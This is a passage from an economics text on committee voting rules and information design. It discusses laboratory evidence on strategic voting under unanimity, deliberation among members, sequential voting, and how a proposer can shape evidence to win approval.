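Ali and colleagues repeated the unanimity games at UCLA. In some of their sessions the groups were standing committees, whose members stayed together for 30 decisions instead of changing groups every round. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, used groups of nine. They ran 48 sessions in Bonn with 18 students each, and based their main results on the last 25 of 50 rounds. When members voted at the same time under unanimity, they approved after an unfavourable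 signal this often:

| Group | Accuracy of signals | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, new groups each round | 70% | 31% | 36% |
| Three members, standing committee | 67% | 32% | 35% |
| Six members, new groups each round | 70% | 65% | 48% |
| Six members, standing committee | 67% | 66% | 52% |
| Nine members, new groups each round | 70% | 77% | 53% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula for a jury that must agree predicts that members of larger groups will approve more readily against their own signals. They do, but the increase is much smaller than predicted.

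Feddersen and Pesendorfer's conclusions about errors matched the results less well. With six members in new groups each round, the theory predicts that 19% of bad projects pass, but only one in 34 did. It also predicts that 52% of good projects pass, but only 27% did. If four votes out of six were enough and everyone followed her own signal, 7% of bad projects would pass. The groups that needed unanimity therefore made fewer false approvals than a majority would have, which is the opposite of the Jury Paradox. But because they also rejected most good projects, they were right only 62% of the time, giving equal weight to good and bad projects. A single member who followed her own signal would have been right 70% of the time.

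Small departures from the theory cause this because their effects multiply under unanimity. In theory, members with a favourable signal always approve, but one in ten did not. Members with an unfavourable signal also approved less often than predicted. Together, these departures lowered the chance that a given member approved a bad project from about 76% to 61%, which lowers the chance that all six members approve it from 19% to 5%.

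Ali and colleagues saw little sign that standing committees found a better way to vote. In the best equilibrium for these groups, two members follow their signals and the rest always approve, and people who met 30 times could have settled into those roles. But standing committees of three and new groups of three both made the right decision about 65% of the time, and standing committees of six did no better than new groups of six. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the remaining differences were statistically significant, because a group's decisions in different rounds are not independent.

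### Noisy best replies

Guarnaschelli and colleagues accounted for some of these departures with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. In its common logit form, a member approves with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)),

where Δ is her expected gain from approving instead of rejecting, and λ measures how precisely she responds to it. At λ = 0 she tosses a coin, and as λ grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the better option. Her vote matters only when she is pivotal, so for a threshold of 1

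Δ = P(good and pivotal) − P(bad and pivotal),

given her signal. The "equilibrium" part means that she correctly anticipates how often her colleagues make mistakes.

Taking a right decision to be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, λ = 12 gives an equilibrium close to the data for new groups with 70% signals:

| | Exact best replies | Noisy best replies, λ = 12 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three members** | | | |
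| Approve after a favourable signal | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Approve after an unfavourable signal | 31% | 40% | 36% |
| Good projects that pass | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| Bad projects that pass | 14% | 19% | 19% |
| **Six members** | | | |
| Approve after a favourable signal | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Approve after an unfavourable signal | 65% | 55% | 48% |
| Good projects that pass | 52% | 30% | 27% |
| Bad projects that pass | 19% | 9% | 3% |

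In the exact equilibrium, a member with an unfavourable signal is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so even a little noise moves her probability of voting to approve towards 50%. That probability rises from 31% in groups of three and falls from 65% in groups of six.

However, the model assumes that members reason about being pivotal, so a good fit doesn't show that they do. Every member in the model works out Δ correctly and errs only in acting on it. The data rule out a committee in which everyone votes sincerely apart from occasional slips, because such slips would not lead half the members of a large group to err in the same direction. But a mixed committee fits the data about as well as the model does. If 36% of members always approved and the rest voted sincerely, members of a group of three would vote to approve after unfavourable signals at the observed rate, without anyone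 making a pivotal inference.

Individual votes in the groups of nine look more like such a mixture than like one population whose members all randomise with the same probabilities. Under unanimity, 31% of Bouton and colleagues' participants always rejected after an unfavourable ball, and 41% always approved. Those who always rejected may be voting sincerely, and those who always approved may be compensating for them. Other models also fit. Esponda and Vespa (2012) report in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that Eyster and Rabin explained the errors in the original jury experiment by assuming that people underestimate how closely others' votes reflect what they know.

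### Reluctance to block, and the names of the options

Esponda and Vespa suggest a simpler reason for approving against one's own signal, which is that some people may not want the responsibility of deciding the matter with a single no vote under unanimity. Such people would also vote differently under majority rule, so comparing votes under the two rules cannot distinguish them from strategic members.

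One of Bouton and colleagues' treatments gives some support to this idea. They changed the jars so that a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the bad jar as from the good one. A single red ball then justified rejection even if all eight other members had blue balls, so both sincere and strategic members with a red ball should have voted to reject. Under unanimity, members with a red ball still voted to approve 10% of the time. Bouton and colleagues tentatively suggest that some participants were reluctant to settle the group's decision on their own. The same reluctance could account for part of the 53% in their main treatment.

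The experiment's main purpose was to test majority rule with a veto, which Bouton and colleagues had recommended over unanimity. With the original jars, groups made mistakes 38% of the time under unanimity, 13% under the veto rule and 12% under plain majority rule. The theory predicts 34%, 10% and 10%, so the ranking is as expected. With the altered jars, where unanimity should do well, the error rates were 10% under unanimity, 13% under the veto rule and 29% under plain majority rule.

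Bouton and colleagues then kept the veto rule but renamed the buttons. "Blue", "red" and "veto blue" became "blue", "abstain" and "red", so "red" was now the veto. A strategic member would ignore the names, because the three options had the same effects as before. With the original jars, mistakes rose from 13% to 36%. Members with a red ball cast a veto 28% of the time, up from 2%, and even some members with a blue ball did so. Many participants evidently chose the button that matched the colour of their ball, at least part of the time. With the altered jars, where a red ball does justify a veto, renaming the buttons made no significant difference.

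### Leaving the decision to those who know

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) tested a different prediction, that uninformed voters will abstain to avoid cancelling out informed ones. In the task, as Houser, Morton and Stratman describe it, one jar holds three red balls and nine white ones, and the other holds three yellow and nine white. A voter who draws a red or yellow ball knows which jar it is, while one who draws a white ball learns nothing. Each then votes for a jar or abstains.

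Uninformed voters often abstained, although voting was free. When the experimenters added partisans who always favoured one jar, uninformed voters tended to vote for the other jar to offset them. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that their results support Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions. In *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections*, the same three researchers found similar patterns in larger groups, but partisans worsened decisions considerably more than the theory predicts.

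These voters acted as if they had considered when their votes would matter, but they may have followed a social norm of leaving decisions to people who know more, an explanation Esponda and Vespa credit to Morton and Tyran. Abstaining also requires less of a voter than the inference a proposer relies on. To abstain, a voter only has to see that others know more than she does, whereas a committee member who receives a private "approve" has to work out what her colleagues must have been told for her vote to matter.

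### Voting with two computers

In all these experiments, it is unclear what each member believed about her colleagues. A member who reasons well may still vote against her signal because her beliefs about the others are mistaken, or vote with it because she expects them to vote oddly. Esponda and Vespa removed this uncertainty by replacing the colleagues with two computers whose rules the participant knew. The 237 participants were students at New York University.

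A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and the experimenter draws one. Two computers see its colour but the participant does not. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each independently votes blue with a known probability and red otherwise. The participant casts the third vote and earns $2 if the majority names the right colour.

Suppose seven of the ten balls are red and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue. In 1,000 rounds, the possibilities would be:

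| Ball | Computers' votes | Rounds | If she votes red | If she votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both red | 700 | Wins | Wins |
| Blue | Both red | 75 | Loses | Loses |
| Blue | One red, one blue | 150 | Loses | Wins |
| Blue | Both blue | 75 | Wins | Wins |

The computers disagree only when the ball is blue, so her vote can matter only then. She should vote blue even though the ball is probably red, and would then win 925 rounds instead of 775. Anyone who notices when her vote counts can see this without calculating probabilities.

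Esponda and Vespa varied the number of red balls and the computers' rules over 45 rounds, sometimes swapping the colours. They counted a participant as strategic once she voted correctly in every remaining round. Only about 10% were strategic from the start. By round 40, 19% of the 60 participants who received no feedback had become strategic, compared with 47% of the 58 who learned the result of every round.

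Of the 79 participants who had not become strategic by round 40, 67 fitted one of two patterns or a mixture of them. Some voted sincerely, choosing whichever colour was more common in the jar. Others conformed, choosing the colour that each computer was more likely to vote for. Conformers responded to the computers' behaviour but did not draw the right inference from it, so a person who fails to reason strategically does not necessarily vote sincerely.

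Esponda and Vespa next asked two questions as hints. The first was how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed, and the second was whether the participant's vote could change the majority's choice if the ball was red. Of the 76 participants who were still not strategic, 38 answered the first question correctly and 62 the second. Only one started voting correctly after the first hint, and five after the second. Many could therefore describe the decisive cases when asked but didn't use that knowledge when they voted. A full written explanation worked better, but afterwards only 57% of participants without feedback and 62% of those with feedback voted correctly in all four test rounds.

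The changing jars and rules did not cause people's confusion. In another treatment, reported in the article's online appendix, Esponda and Vespa kept the jar at seven red balls and the computers' probability at one-half throughout, and showed 59 participants the result of every earlier round. By round 40, 49% were strategic, about the same as the 47% with changing conditions and feedback.

### Imagined votes and observed votes

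A participant could fail this task by not thinking about the case in which the computers disagree, or by thinking about it and failing to conclude that the ball must be blue. To tell these failures apart, Esponda and Vespa gave another 58 participants the same problem but showed them the computers' votes before they voted. If the votes were split, a participant knew that hers would decide the outcome. She no longer had to imagine the split, but she still had to infer the ball's colour from it.

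About three-quarters of these participants now voted correctly, compared with about a fifth of those who voted at the same time as the computers and got no feedback. After another 45 rounds of practice, mostly with split votes, the share was around 80%. Esponda and Vespa then asked the same people to advise somebody who would have to vote before seeing the computers' votes. Only 21% gave the right advice in all three test cases. The rest inferred nothing from a hypothetical disagreement, though most of them had already drawn the correct conclusion from real disagreements dozens of times.

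The comparison also rules out indifference as the main explanation. Participants who saw the votes learned that their own rarely mattered, because votes were split in a median of only seven of the first 45 rounds, yet they still voted correctly when their vote could decide the outcome.

A third version with 61 participants shows that the difficulty also arises when the other voters have no private information. The computers voted without seeing the ball, and the participant won if at least one of the three votes matched its colour. The computers never both voted blue, so at least one always voted red, and the participant should have voted blue to cover the other colour. Participants again had to consider which combinations of events were possible, and by round 40, 64% still did not vote blue consistently.

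Later experiments found the same problem outside voting. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2024) studied several classic errors, including overbidding in auctions, in situations where a choice affects the payoff in some cases but not in others. They compared the usual presentation of each problem with one that directs attention to the cases where the choice matters. People often chose differently in the two presentations, and these inconsistencies explain a large part of the errors.

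Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, split such reasoning into drawing a conclusion from a piece of news before it arrives and comparing the different pieces of news that might arrive. They report that people treat hypothetical news as less informative than it is, and that comparing possibilities is harder when the signals are asymmetric. A proposer's best test is asymmetric, since only its unfavourable result is conclusive.

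### What this means for a proposer

*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), the published version of the work with computers, reports that 50% to 80% of people vote wrongly, depending on feedback. Between a fifth and half of people therefore reason as the theory assumes, in a task far simpler than judging a proposer's private messages. A fifth is probably the better guide for many committees, because a committee that rejects a project seldom finds out whether it was good. Experts who vote often might do better than students, but the experience of these standing committees and the failure of the hints give no strong reason to expect it.

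Numbers like these matter most for the finding that a proposer can win almost certain approval under any rule short of unanimity. In the two-vote scheme for the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, a strategic member obeys "approve" because she expects to be pivotal only when the project is good. But if a colleague might be sincere and reject, she can also be pivotal when all three members have received "approve". That happens with nearly every project, and most of those projects are bad. If each colleague is independently sincere with the same probability, even the most lenient member should disobey once that probability exceeds 0.25%. In the more robust version, where every good project brings exactly two "approve" messages, the most lenient member should obey until the probability reaches 14%, and the strictest until it reaches 4%.

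The laboratory rates are far above these limits. If the people who fail to reason strategically are sincere, near-certain approval seems to apply only to ideal voters, and a proposer would do better to design messages that persuade sincere members, which would give him a 52.5% chance of approval with this committee. The conforming participants are a reason for caution, though, because someone who votes as she expects her colleagues to vote might follow a recommendation to approve without considering when her vote matters. The proposer could then succeed for reasons the theory doesn't cover.

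The same failure of reasoning protects a unanimity committee whose members privately receive independent studies, but the committee of three loses this protection once two members are strategic. At the rates found in the laboratory, a randomly chosen committee of three would have at least two strategic members between 10% and 50% of the time.

None of these experiments has a proposer, and no published experiment appears to have tested unanimity with a human one. As a first step, a computer could play the proposer and use fixed tests. Three participants, with thresholds of doubt of 4, 2 and 1 set through their payments, would vote by unanimity on projects that are good 30% of the time. Some groups would see the result of a shared test that passes 10.7% of bad projects. In other groups, each member would privately see the result of her own independent test, which passes 47.5% of bad projects.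 After favourable results, strategic members should approve with either kind of test, and sincere members only with the shared test.

A participant would then replace the computer and choose the tests, knowing whether the project needed two votes or three. If Alonso and Câmara are right, proposers who show their evidence publicly will choose tests that pass 21% of bad projects under the two-vote rule and 11% under unanimity. If the prediction failed, running the computer treatments as well would show whether proposers had chosen poor tests or members had misread good ones.

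## Whether members share what they were told

Most committees meet before they vote. If members tell each other everything the proposer sent them, they know as much as if he had published it all, so no set of private messages can win him more approvals than his best public test. Many private schemes win far fewer approvals than that test when members share their messages, because the proposer designed them for members who keep their messages to themselves.

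### What pooled messages reveal

The next table covers three-member committees that need two votes to approve a project. Projects are good for everyone 30% of the time and bad for everyone otherwise. Members with different thresholds of doubt vote strategically unless they pool their messages, while identical members vote sincerely.

| Thresholds of doubt | Proposer's scheme | Approval without sharing | Approval with honest sharing |
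|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Public test | 60% | 60% |
| 1, 1, 1 | Independent private studies | 58% | 35.5% |
| 1, 1, 1 | Honest and partisan economists | 75% | 30% |
| 4, 2, 1 | Public test | 45% | 45% |
| 4, 2, 1 | Changing coalitions of exactly two members | 48% | 12% |
| 4, 2, 1 | Near-certain approval | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The two economists come from the example by Kerman and colleagues. All three members receive a favourable report if the proposal is good, and at most two do if it is bad. Members who compare reports therefore learn whether the proposal is good. They approve only the 30% of proposals that are good, and each expects to gain 0.3 instead of losing 0.15.

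The near-certain scheme fails for the opposite reason, because members learn almost nothing from pooling their messages. For nearly every project they receive three "approve" messages, which leave them about as doubtful as they were at the start, so they all reject. The only projects that still pass are the 300 good ones in 100,000 for which they receive exactly two "approve" messages.

A proposer who expects honest sharing will therefore go back to public evidence. For the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, the switch lowers his success rate from almost 100% to 45%, but talking cannot lower it further. Talking also makes no difference when he uses public evidence to win over a different majority each time, since the members have nothing left to tell each other.

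The near-certain scheme can fail even if only two of the three members compare messages. If those two vote no whenever both were told to approve, and all three otherwise follow their recommendations, the scheme passes only 0.2% of projects, all of them good, and no member wants to vote differently. Partial sharing is not always so effective. *Persuading communicating voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2021) finds that when sincere members see only their neighbours' messages in a fixed network, a network with more links can leave the proposer better off.

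Under unanimity, strategic members gain nothing by sharing, because each already votes as if she knew that all her colleagues had been told to approve. Sharing can hurt sincere members. If three sincere members privately receive independent studies and keep the results to themselves, only 1% of bad projects get all three votes. If they share the results, the proposer can use the laxer studies that would persuade strategic members, which raises the share of bad projects that pass to 10.7% and lowers the strictest member's expected payoff from 0.27 to zero.

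### Honesty among members who agree

Coughlan defends unanimous juries by adding two features of real trials to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. The first is the mistrial. If the jury must also be unanimous to acquit, a lone vote against conviction leads to a mistrial instead of freeing the defendant. The second is limited communication, which Coughlan models as a straw vote in which jurors cast non-binding votes in private and learn the totals before voting for real. Coughlan finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium with either feature, and unanimity then performs best.

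The earlier example of a jury of twelve, in which seven signs of guilt justify a conviction, shows how a straw vote helps. If the others report honestly, a juror's report changes the verdict only when exactly six of her eleven colleagues have signs of guilt. In that case, she wants to convict if she has a sign of guilt and acquit if she has a sign of innocence, so she has no reason to lie.

After an honest straw vote, all twelve jurors want the same verdict, so the voting rule no longer affects the outcome. Under unanimity, they convict 0.39% of innocent defendants and acquit 1.9% of guilty ones, compared with 0.69% and 65.5% without the straw vote.

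The choice of rule also stops mattering when a proposer supplies part of the evidence, provided members share their signals honestly. In the earlier example with a 40% chance of a good project, three members had their own signals and a proposer ran a public test. Each member's expected payoff was 0.149 under a two-vote rule and 0.200 under unanimity. With honest sharing, it is 0.244 under either rule. The proposer then runs the more informative test he would use under unanimity, and after a favourable result the members approve unless all three of their own signals are unfavourable.

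Members with different thresholds can still be honest with each other if they would always agree on the decision after pooling their information. The committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 meets this condition when it faces the near-certain scheme, which is the proposer's most powerful. All three members want to approve if there are exactly two "approve" messages and to reject if there are one or three, so none of them can gain by misleading the others.

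The members also agree after every combination of messages in Bardhi and Guo's two-member example, where one vote is enough and some projects are good for only one member. If neither member would approve without evidence, honest sharing lowers the approval rate from 99.7% to about 0.5%.

### Honesty among members who may disagree

Members with different standards may have reason to mislead each other. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* that unanimity makes this problem worse. Their example is a jury of three in a case where guilt and innocence are equally likely. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three have seen signs of guilt, while a lenient one wants to convict if at least one has. Each juror knows her own type but not her colleagues'. The jurors announce their signs simultaneously and then vote.

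Under unanimity, a lenient juror with a sign of innocence should lie if she expects the others to be honest. Her announcement can change the verdict only if both colleagues have signs of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. She wants a conviction in that case, and she can get one by claiming to have a sign of guilt. She risks nothing by lying, because she can still block the conviction with her own vote if she concludes from the other announcements that the defendant should go free.

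Majority rule makes the same lie risky. If both colleagues are lenient and have signs of innocence, her claim persuades them to convict, and she cannot stop them. Let p be the accuracy of the signs and q the probability that a juror is cautious. Two cautious colleagues with signs of guilt, whom she would like to mislead, occur with probability q²p(1 − p). Two lenient colleagues with signs of innocence, whom she would regret misleading, occur with probability (1 − q)²(p³ + (1 − p)³). She considers both kinds of wrong verdict equally bad, so she tells the truth if

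((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

If the signs are 80% accurate and each type is equally likely, lying would help her 4% of the time and hurt her 13% of the time. A cautious juror with a sign of guilt faces the same problem in reverse. At this accuracy, both types are honest if the probability that a juror is cautious is between about 36% and 64%. If the signs are only 60% accurate, the range shrinks to about 48% to 52%.

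Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that complete honesty is an equilibrium under unanimity only if the members could never disagree after pooling their evidence. If it is an equilibrium under unanimity, it is also one under every other rule, but the reverse does not hold. Their proof assumes that:

- every combination of standards and evidence is possible;
- some evidence would persuade everyone to approve;
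- members agree about which evidence is more favourable, though not about how much more.

The result for unanimity holds whether or not members know each other's standards. But under majority rule, uncertainty about those standards can make honesty possible, because a member has more to lose from lying when the others may share her standard. Austen-Smith and Feddersen therefore warn that requiring members to declare their biases before a discussion can discourage them from sharing evidence.

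Majority rule does not guarantee honesty either. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) presents a model in which truthful equilibria exist only if members of every possible type are optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora finds that when voters' interests partly conflict, truthful communication is never an equilibrium in a large enough electorate, whatever the voting rule.

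Complete honesty is also a demanding requirement. Austen-Smith and Feddersen do not work out which rule leads to better decisions when members reveal only part of what they know, so their theorem does not show that a committee whose members have different standards should give up unanimity.

### What free discussion makes possible

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) let members communicate freely before voting. They find that all rules requiring at least two votes, but not unanimity, then allow the same set of outcomes. A committee of twelve can therefore reach the same decisions under a seven-vote rule as under an eleven-vote rule. Unanimity allows only some of these outcomes.

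In the proof, the members settle the decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can change the result unless the rule requires unanimity, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. Whether a member wants to reveal her information depends only on how it affects the decision, and that effect is the same under all these rules. One round of public announcements is enough. If the decision has to be partly random, two members can also announce random numbers, which the committee combines into a lottery that neither controls.

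In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, four jurors each receive a sign of guilt or innocence that is correct three times in four. Two need to be 40% sure of guilt to convict, and the other two need to be 60% sure. If two votes are enough to convict and the jurors don't discuss the case, there is an equilibrium in which the first three jurors vote according to their own signs and the fourth always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts if at least two of the first three have signs of guilt.

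Under a three-vote rule, this would require the fourth juror always to vote to convict. She refuses if she has a sign of innocence, because her vote would matter only when exactly two of the others had signs of guilt, and in that case she is only 50% sure of guilt. The jurors could instead report to a mediator, who recommends one verdict to all of them. If the fourth juror has a sign of innocence and hears "convict", she learns only that at least two of the first three had signs of guilt. That makes her 64% sure of guilt, so she follows the recommendation.

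These results are compatible with the others because they concern possible outcomes rather than predict which will occur. Coughlan's jurors agree once they have shared their evidence, so any rule can lead them to the same verdict. Austen-Smith and Feddersen consider members who might disagree, and ask whether they will reveal everything in a single round of announcements. Gerardi and Yariv allow any form of communication and every equilibrium it permits, including those in which members share little.

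The shared set of outcomes includes bad ones. Suppose twelve jurors have no private information, and nine of them want to acquit. Under any rule that requires between two and eleven votes to convict, there is an equilibrium in which all twelve vote to convict, since no single juror can change the verdict. If jurors instead always vote for the verdict they prefer, the jury convicts when the rule requires three votes or fewer and acquits when it requires four or more. Gerardi and Yariv show that their equivalence holds without such self-defeating votes under two further conditions: the information of each juror's colleagues could persuade her to choose either verdict, and her own information sometimes matters to her.

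Under unanimity, each member can still refuse to approve after a discussion, so the obedience condition that limits a proposer still applies. It rules out some outcomes, including near-certain approval. Free discussion therefore preserves the sharp divide that Bardhi and Guo find between unanimity and every other rule.

### When members ignore the discussion

Bardhi and Guo point out that adding a discussion never removes the proposer's favourite equilibrium. If every member expects her colleagues' statements to be meaningless, she ignores them and makes meaningless statements herself. Everyone then votes according to her private message, as before. A single member cannot change this by speaking honestly, because nobody will act on what she says.

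The committee therefore benefits from talking only if its members expect each other to be honest and to listen. In the near-certain scheme, all three members prefer that equilibrium, because each expects to gain 0.003 if they share honestly but to lose far more if they ignore each other. It seems unlikely that members who can talk freely would keep following messages that harm them all, but the usual assumption that the committee plays the proposer's favourite equilibrium implies that they do.

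Bardhi and Guo note that regulators often face legal and bureaucratic obstacles to sharing information with each other. When approval doesn't require a unanimous vote, these obstacles can make it much easier for an industry to get bad projects approved.

### Evidence that members can show each other

The lenient juror in Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example can falsely claim to have seen a sign of guilt. If jurors could instead show their evidence, she could only hide her sign of innocence, and her colleagues could treat silence as a sign of innocence. Under unanimity, nobody would then gain by staying silent, because a juror with a sign of guilt can simply vote to acquit if she wants an acquittal, and will show her evidence if she wants a conviction.

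*Deliberation, disclosure of information, and voting* (Jackson and Tan, 2013) studies experts who advise voters and can conceal their private signals but cannot lie about them. In this model, unanimity can lead to more disclosure and a higher total payoff than simple majority rule. Jackson and Tan also warn that the rule under which experts disclose the most is not always best for the group, which might prefer a rule that leads to less disclosure but makes better use of the information.

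Jackson and Tan's model fits a committee that receives written briefings better than one whose members can only describe private conversations, because members with written briefings can pass them around.

### Discussion in the laboratory

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested how discussion affects group decisions under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with participants' interests varying from common to conflicting. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. When participants could talk, the differences between rules became significantly smaller and decisions improved under every rule. Participants consistently revealed their private information, and they sent their messages publicly.

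Gerardi and Yariv report that Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey included Coughlan's straw vote in their jury experiment and found that participants tended to reveal their signals, though less fully than Coughlan predicted. This supports the view that people share more readily than the theory of conflicting interests implies, but don't always share everything.

Sharing might also make the reasoning easier, because members who pool their messages don't have to imagine what their colleagues were told. Most of Esponda and Vespa's participants drew the right conclusion from votes they had seen, but not from votes they had to imagine.

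Members still have to know how the proposer generates the messages. Someone who only counts favourable messages would approve whenever at least two of the three members had received one. But in the scheme with two economists, two favourable reports and one unfavourable report prove that the proposal is bad. If members shared their reports honestly and then followed the majority of them, the proposer would win 75% of the time, the same as if they had never spoken. In the near-certain scheme, he would still win 99.7% of the time.

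## Whether it matters that members vote in turn

Members who never discuss a project can still learn from one another if they vote in turn. City councils and legislatures often vote by roll call, so the last member to answer has heard all the other votes. Earlier votes can then reveal the private messages that led to them.

### Why the order does not matter under unanimity

Bardhi and Guo consider a proposer who approaches the members one at a time, in a fixed order, with each member seeing all earlier decisions. They prove that if evidence is best for him when members vote simultaneously, it is also best when they vote in turn, whatever the order. A member's vote matters only if everyone before her has approved and everyone after her will. When voting simultaneously, she already considers only the cases where all the others approve, so her obedience condition stays the same.

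What changes is how much she has to imagine. Suppose the members with thresholds of doubt 4, 2 and 1 each receive the result of an independent test that passes every good project and 47.5% of bad ones. If everyone follows her own test, a member with a favourable result can conclude the following:

| Position in the vote | Approvals she has seen | Belief from what she has seen | Belief if later members also approve |
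|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 47% | 80% |
| Second | 1 | 66% | 80% |
| Third | 2 | 80% | 80% |

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, found a similar equivalence for members who have their own information and face no proposer. Under unanimity, every equilibrium of the simultaneous vote in which the project sometimes passes has a counterpart in every voting order, and vice versa. This holds even if members differ in their interests or in the quality of their information.

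Under other rules, less carries over from simultaneous voting to voting in turn. If the members are alike and all use their information in the same way, an equilibrium of the simultaneous vote is still an equilibrium when they vote in turn. Each member votes as if exactly k − 1 colleagues have said yes, and it doesn't matter to her which ones. It would matter if some colleagues were better informed than others.

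Voting in turn can also create new equilibria. In one of Dekel and Piccione's examples, approval requires two votes out of three, but the project is worth approving only if all three members have good signals. The first member votes yes if her signal is bad and no if it is good. The other two vote no if she voted yes, and otherwise follow their own signals. The committee then always decides correctly, which no simultaneous vote could achieve.

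### Seeing a no vote under a weaker rule

The scheme with an honest and a partisan economist wins 75% of the time when three sincere members vote at once and two votes are enough. Now let them vote in turn. A sincere member treats the votes she has seen as evidence, but she still ignores what later votes might imply. Kerman and colleagues give the probability of each combination of reports, which for 1,000 proposals means:

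| Reports to members 1, 2 and 3 | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Voting at once | Voting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All favourable | 300 | 0 | Passes 3–0 | Passes 3–0 |
| Only member 3's unfavourable | 0 | 150 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Only member 2's unfavourable | 0 | 150 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Only member 1's unfavourable | 0 | 150 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 0–3 |
| All unfavourable | 0 | 250 | Fails | Fails |

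Member 1 approves after a favourable report because she is then 50% sure that the proposal is good. If member 2 sees that yes vote and also has a favourable report, the proposal is one of 300 good and 150 bad ones, so she approves too. Only bad proposals get unfavourable reports, so anyone who sees a no vote rejects. The committee passes only the 450 proposals (45%) in the first two rows of the table.

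Each member now expects to gain 0.15 instead of losing 0.15. Strategic members who vote simultaneously can reach the same result if one of them always votes no, but when members vote in turn, nobody has to reason about being pivotal. They still need to know, as they do when they share their reports, that a single unfavourable report proves the proposal bad.

A proposer who expects members to vote in turn would redesign his messages, but he could not get back to 75%. The second yes vote passes the proposal, and the member who casts it must be at least 50% sure at that point that the proposal is good. At least half of the proposals that pass are therefore good. Since only 30% of all proposals are good, no more than 60% can pass, and the public study already achieves that. The argument works for any number of required votes, as long as the members are sincere and equally cautious. With ten such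 members and a six-vote rule, private messages can get 71.4% of bad proposals approved if everyone votes at once, but only 42.9% if they vote in turn.

Strategic members do not get this protection. Consider the near-certain scheme for thresholds 4, 2 and 1, in which exactly two "approve" messages go out only when the project is good. Suppose the first member has voted yes and the second has been told to approve. She is only about 30% sure that the project is good, and her yes would pass it. But if she voted no, the third member would assume that she had been told to reject. A third member who had been told to approve would then conclude that exactly two "approve" messages had gone out and that the project was good, and would vote yes. The second member's no therefore cannot stop the bad projects. It would block only the good ones for which the third member has been told to reject, so she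 votes yes. The scheme still passes 99.7% of projects in this equilibrium.

The proposer may also influence what members learn about earlier votes, which *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) treats as part of the design problem. In the case of the two economists, he would keep the votes secret and recover his 75%.

### A proposer who adapts his evidence

So far the proposer has fixed his messages before the first vote. In *Persuasion with Multiple Actions* (Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2024), he can release public evidence in stages, and one person makes an irrevocable decision after each stage.

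Most of their paper is about separate decisions, such as those of regulators in different countries who investigate the same company. Each regulator has her own good or bad state, the states may be correlated in any way, and the company wants as many approvals as possible. All the evidence is public, so whatever persuades one regulator also affects the others. In two of the paper's examples, each of two regulators starts out 50% sure that approval would be right, and the company can expect this many approvals:

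| Relation between the two cases | Belief each regulator needs | Both decide at once | Fixed order | Order depends on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for both or for neither | 60% and 80% | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Good for exactly one | 80% and 80% | 1 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

In the example where the cases are good for both regulators or for neither, the company approaches the more lenient regulator first. With probability 5/6, a test leaves her 60% sure that approval is right, and she approves. A second test then leaves the stricter regulator 80% sure with probability 3/4, and otherwise proves that approval is wrong. By then the lenient regulator cannot take back her approval. If the company approached the stricter regulator first, the lenient one would see the same evidence, and the expected number of approvals would fall back to 1.25.

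When the case is good for exactly one regulator, the company does best by waiting to see which one the evidence favours before choosing whom to ask first. Its first test leaves one regulator 80% sure and the other 20% sure. It asks the more confident one for a decision, then runs another test that wins over her colleague one time in four. Khantadze and colleagues show that a company that can choose the order after seeing evidence always does as well as if it could persuade each regulator privately. It releases the evidence in steps small enough that no regulator's belief jumps past the point at which the company wants her to decide.

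These gains disappear when the regulators form a committee that must agree. Suppose the project is good for exactly one of two members, and the first is 80% sure that it is good for her. Her approval matters only if the second member approves later, which will happen only after evidence that the project is probably good for the second member and so probably bad for her. If she is strategic, she therefore refuses. Khantadze and colleagues prove in general that a proposer gains nothing by releasing public evidence in stages under unanimity.

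Under majority rule, voting in turn can matter. In one example, a project is either good for members 1 and 2 and bad for member 3, or the reverse, with equal probability. To vote for it, member 1 must be 70% sure that it is good for her, and the other two must be 80% sure that it is good for them. If all three vote at once, the proposer can win only with the votes of members 1 and 2. He leaves them both 80% sure with probability 5/8, and the project then passes.

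If they vote in turn, he first runs a test that leaves member 1 either 70% sure that the project is good for her, with probability 5/7, or certain that it is bad for her. She approves at 70%, and he then needs only one more vote. A second test either raises the probability that the project is good for members 1 and 2 from 70% to 80% or lowers it to 20%. At 80%, member 2 approves. At 20%, member 3 is 80% sure that the project is good for her, so she approves instead. The project therefore passes whenever member 1 approves, which is 71.4% of the time. Member 1's expected gain falls from 0.21 to zero, and member 2 goes from breaking even to an expected loss of 0.36.

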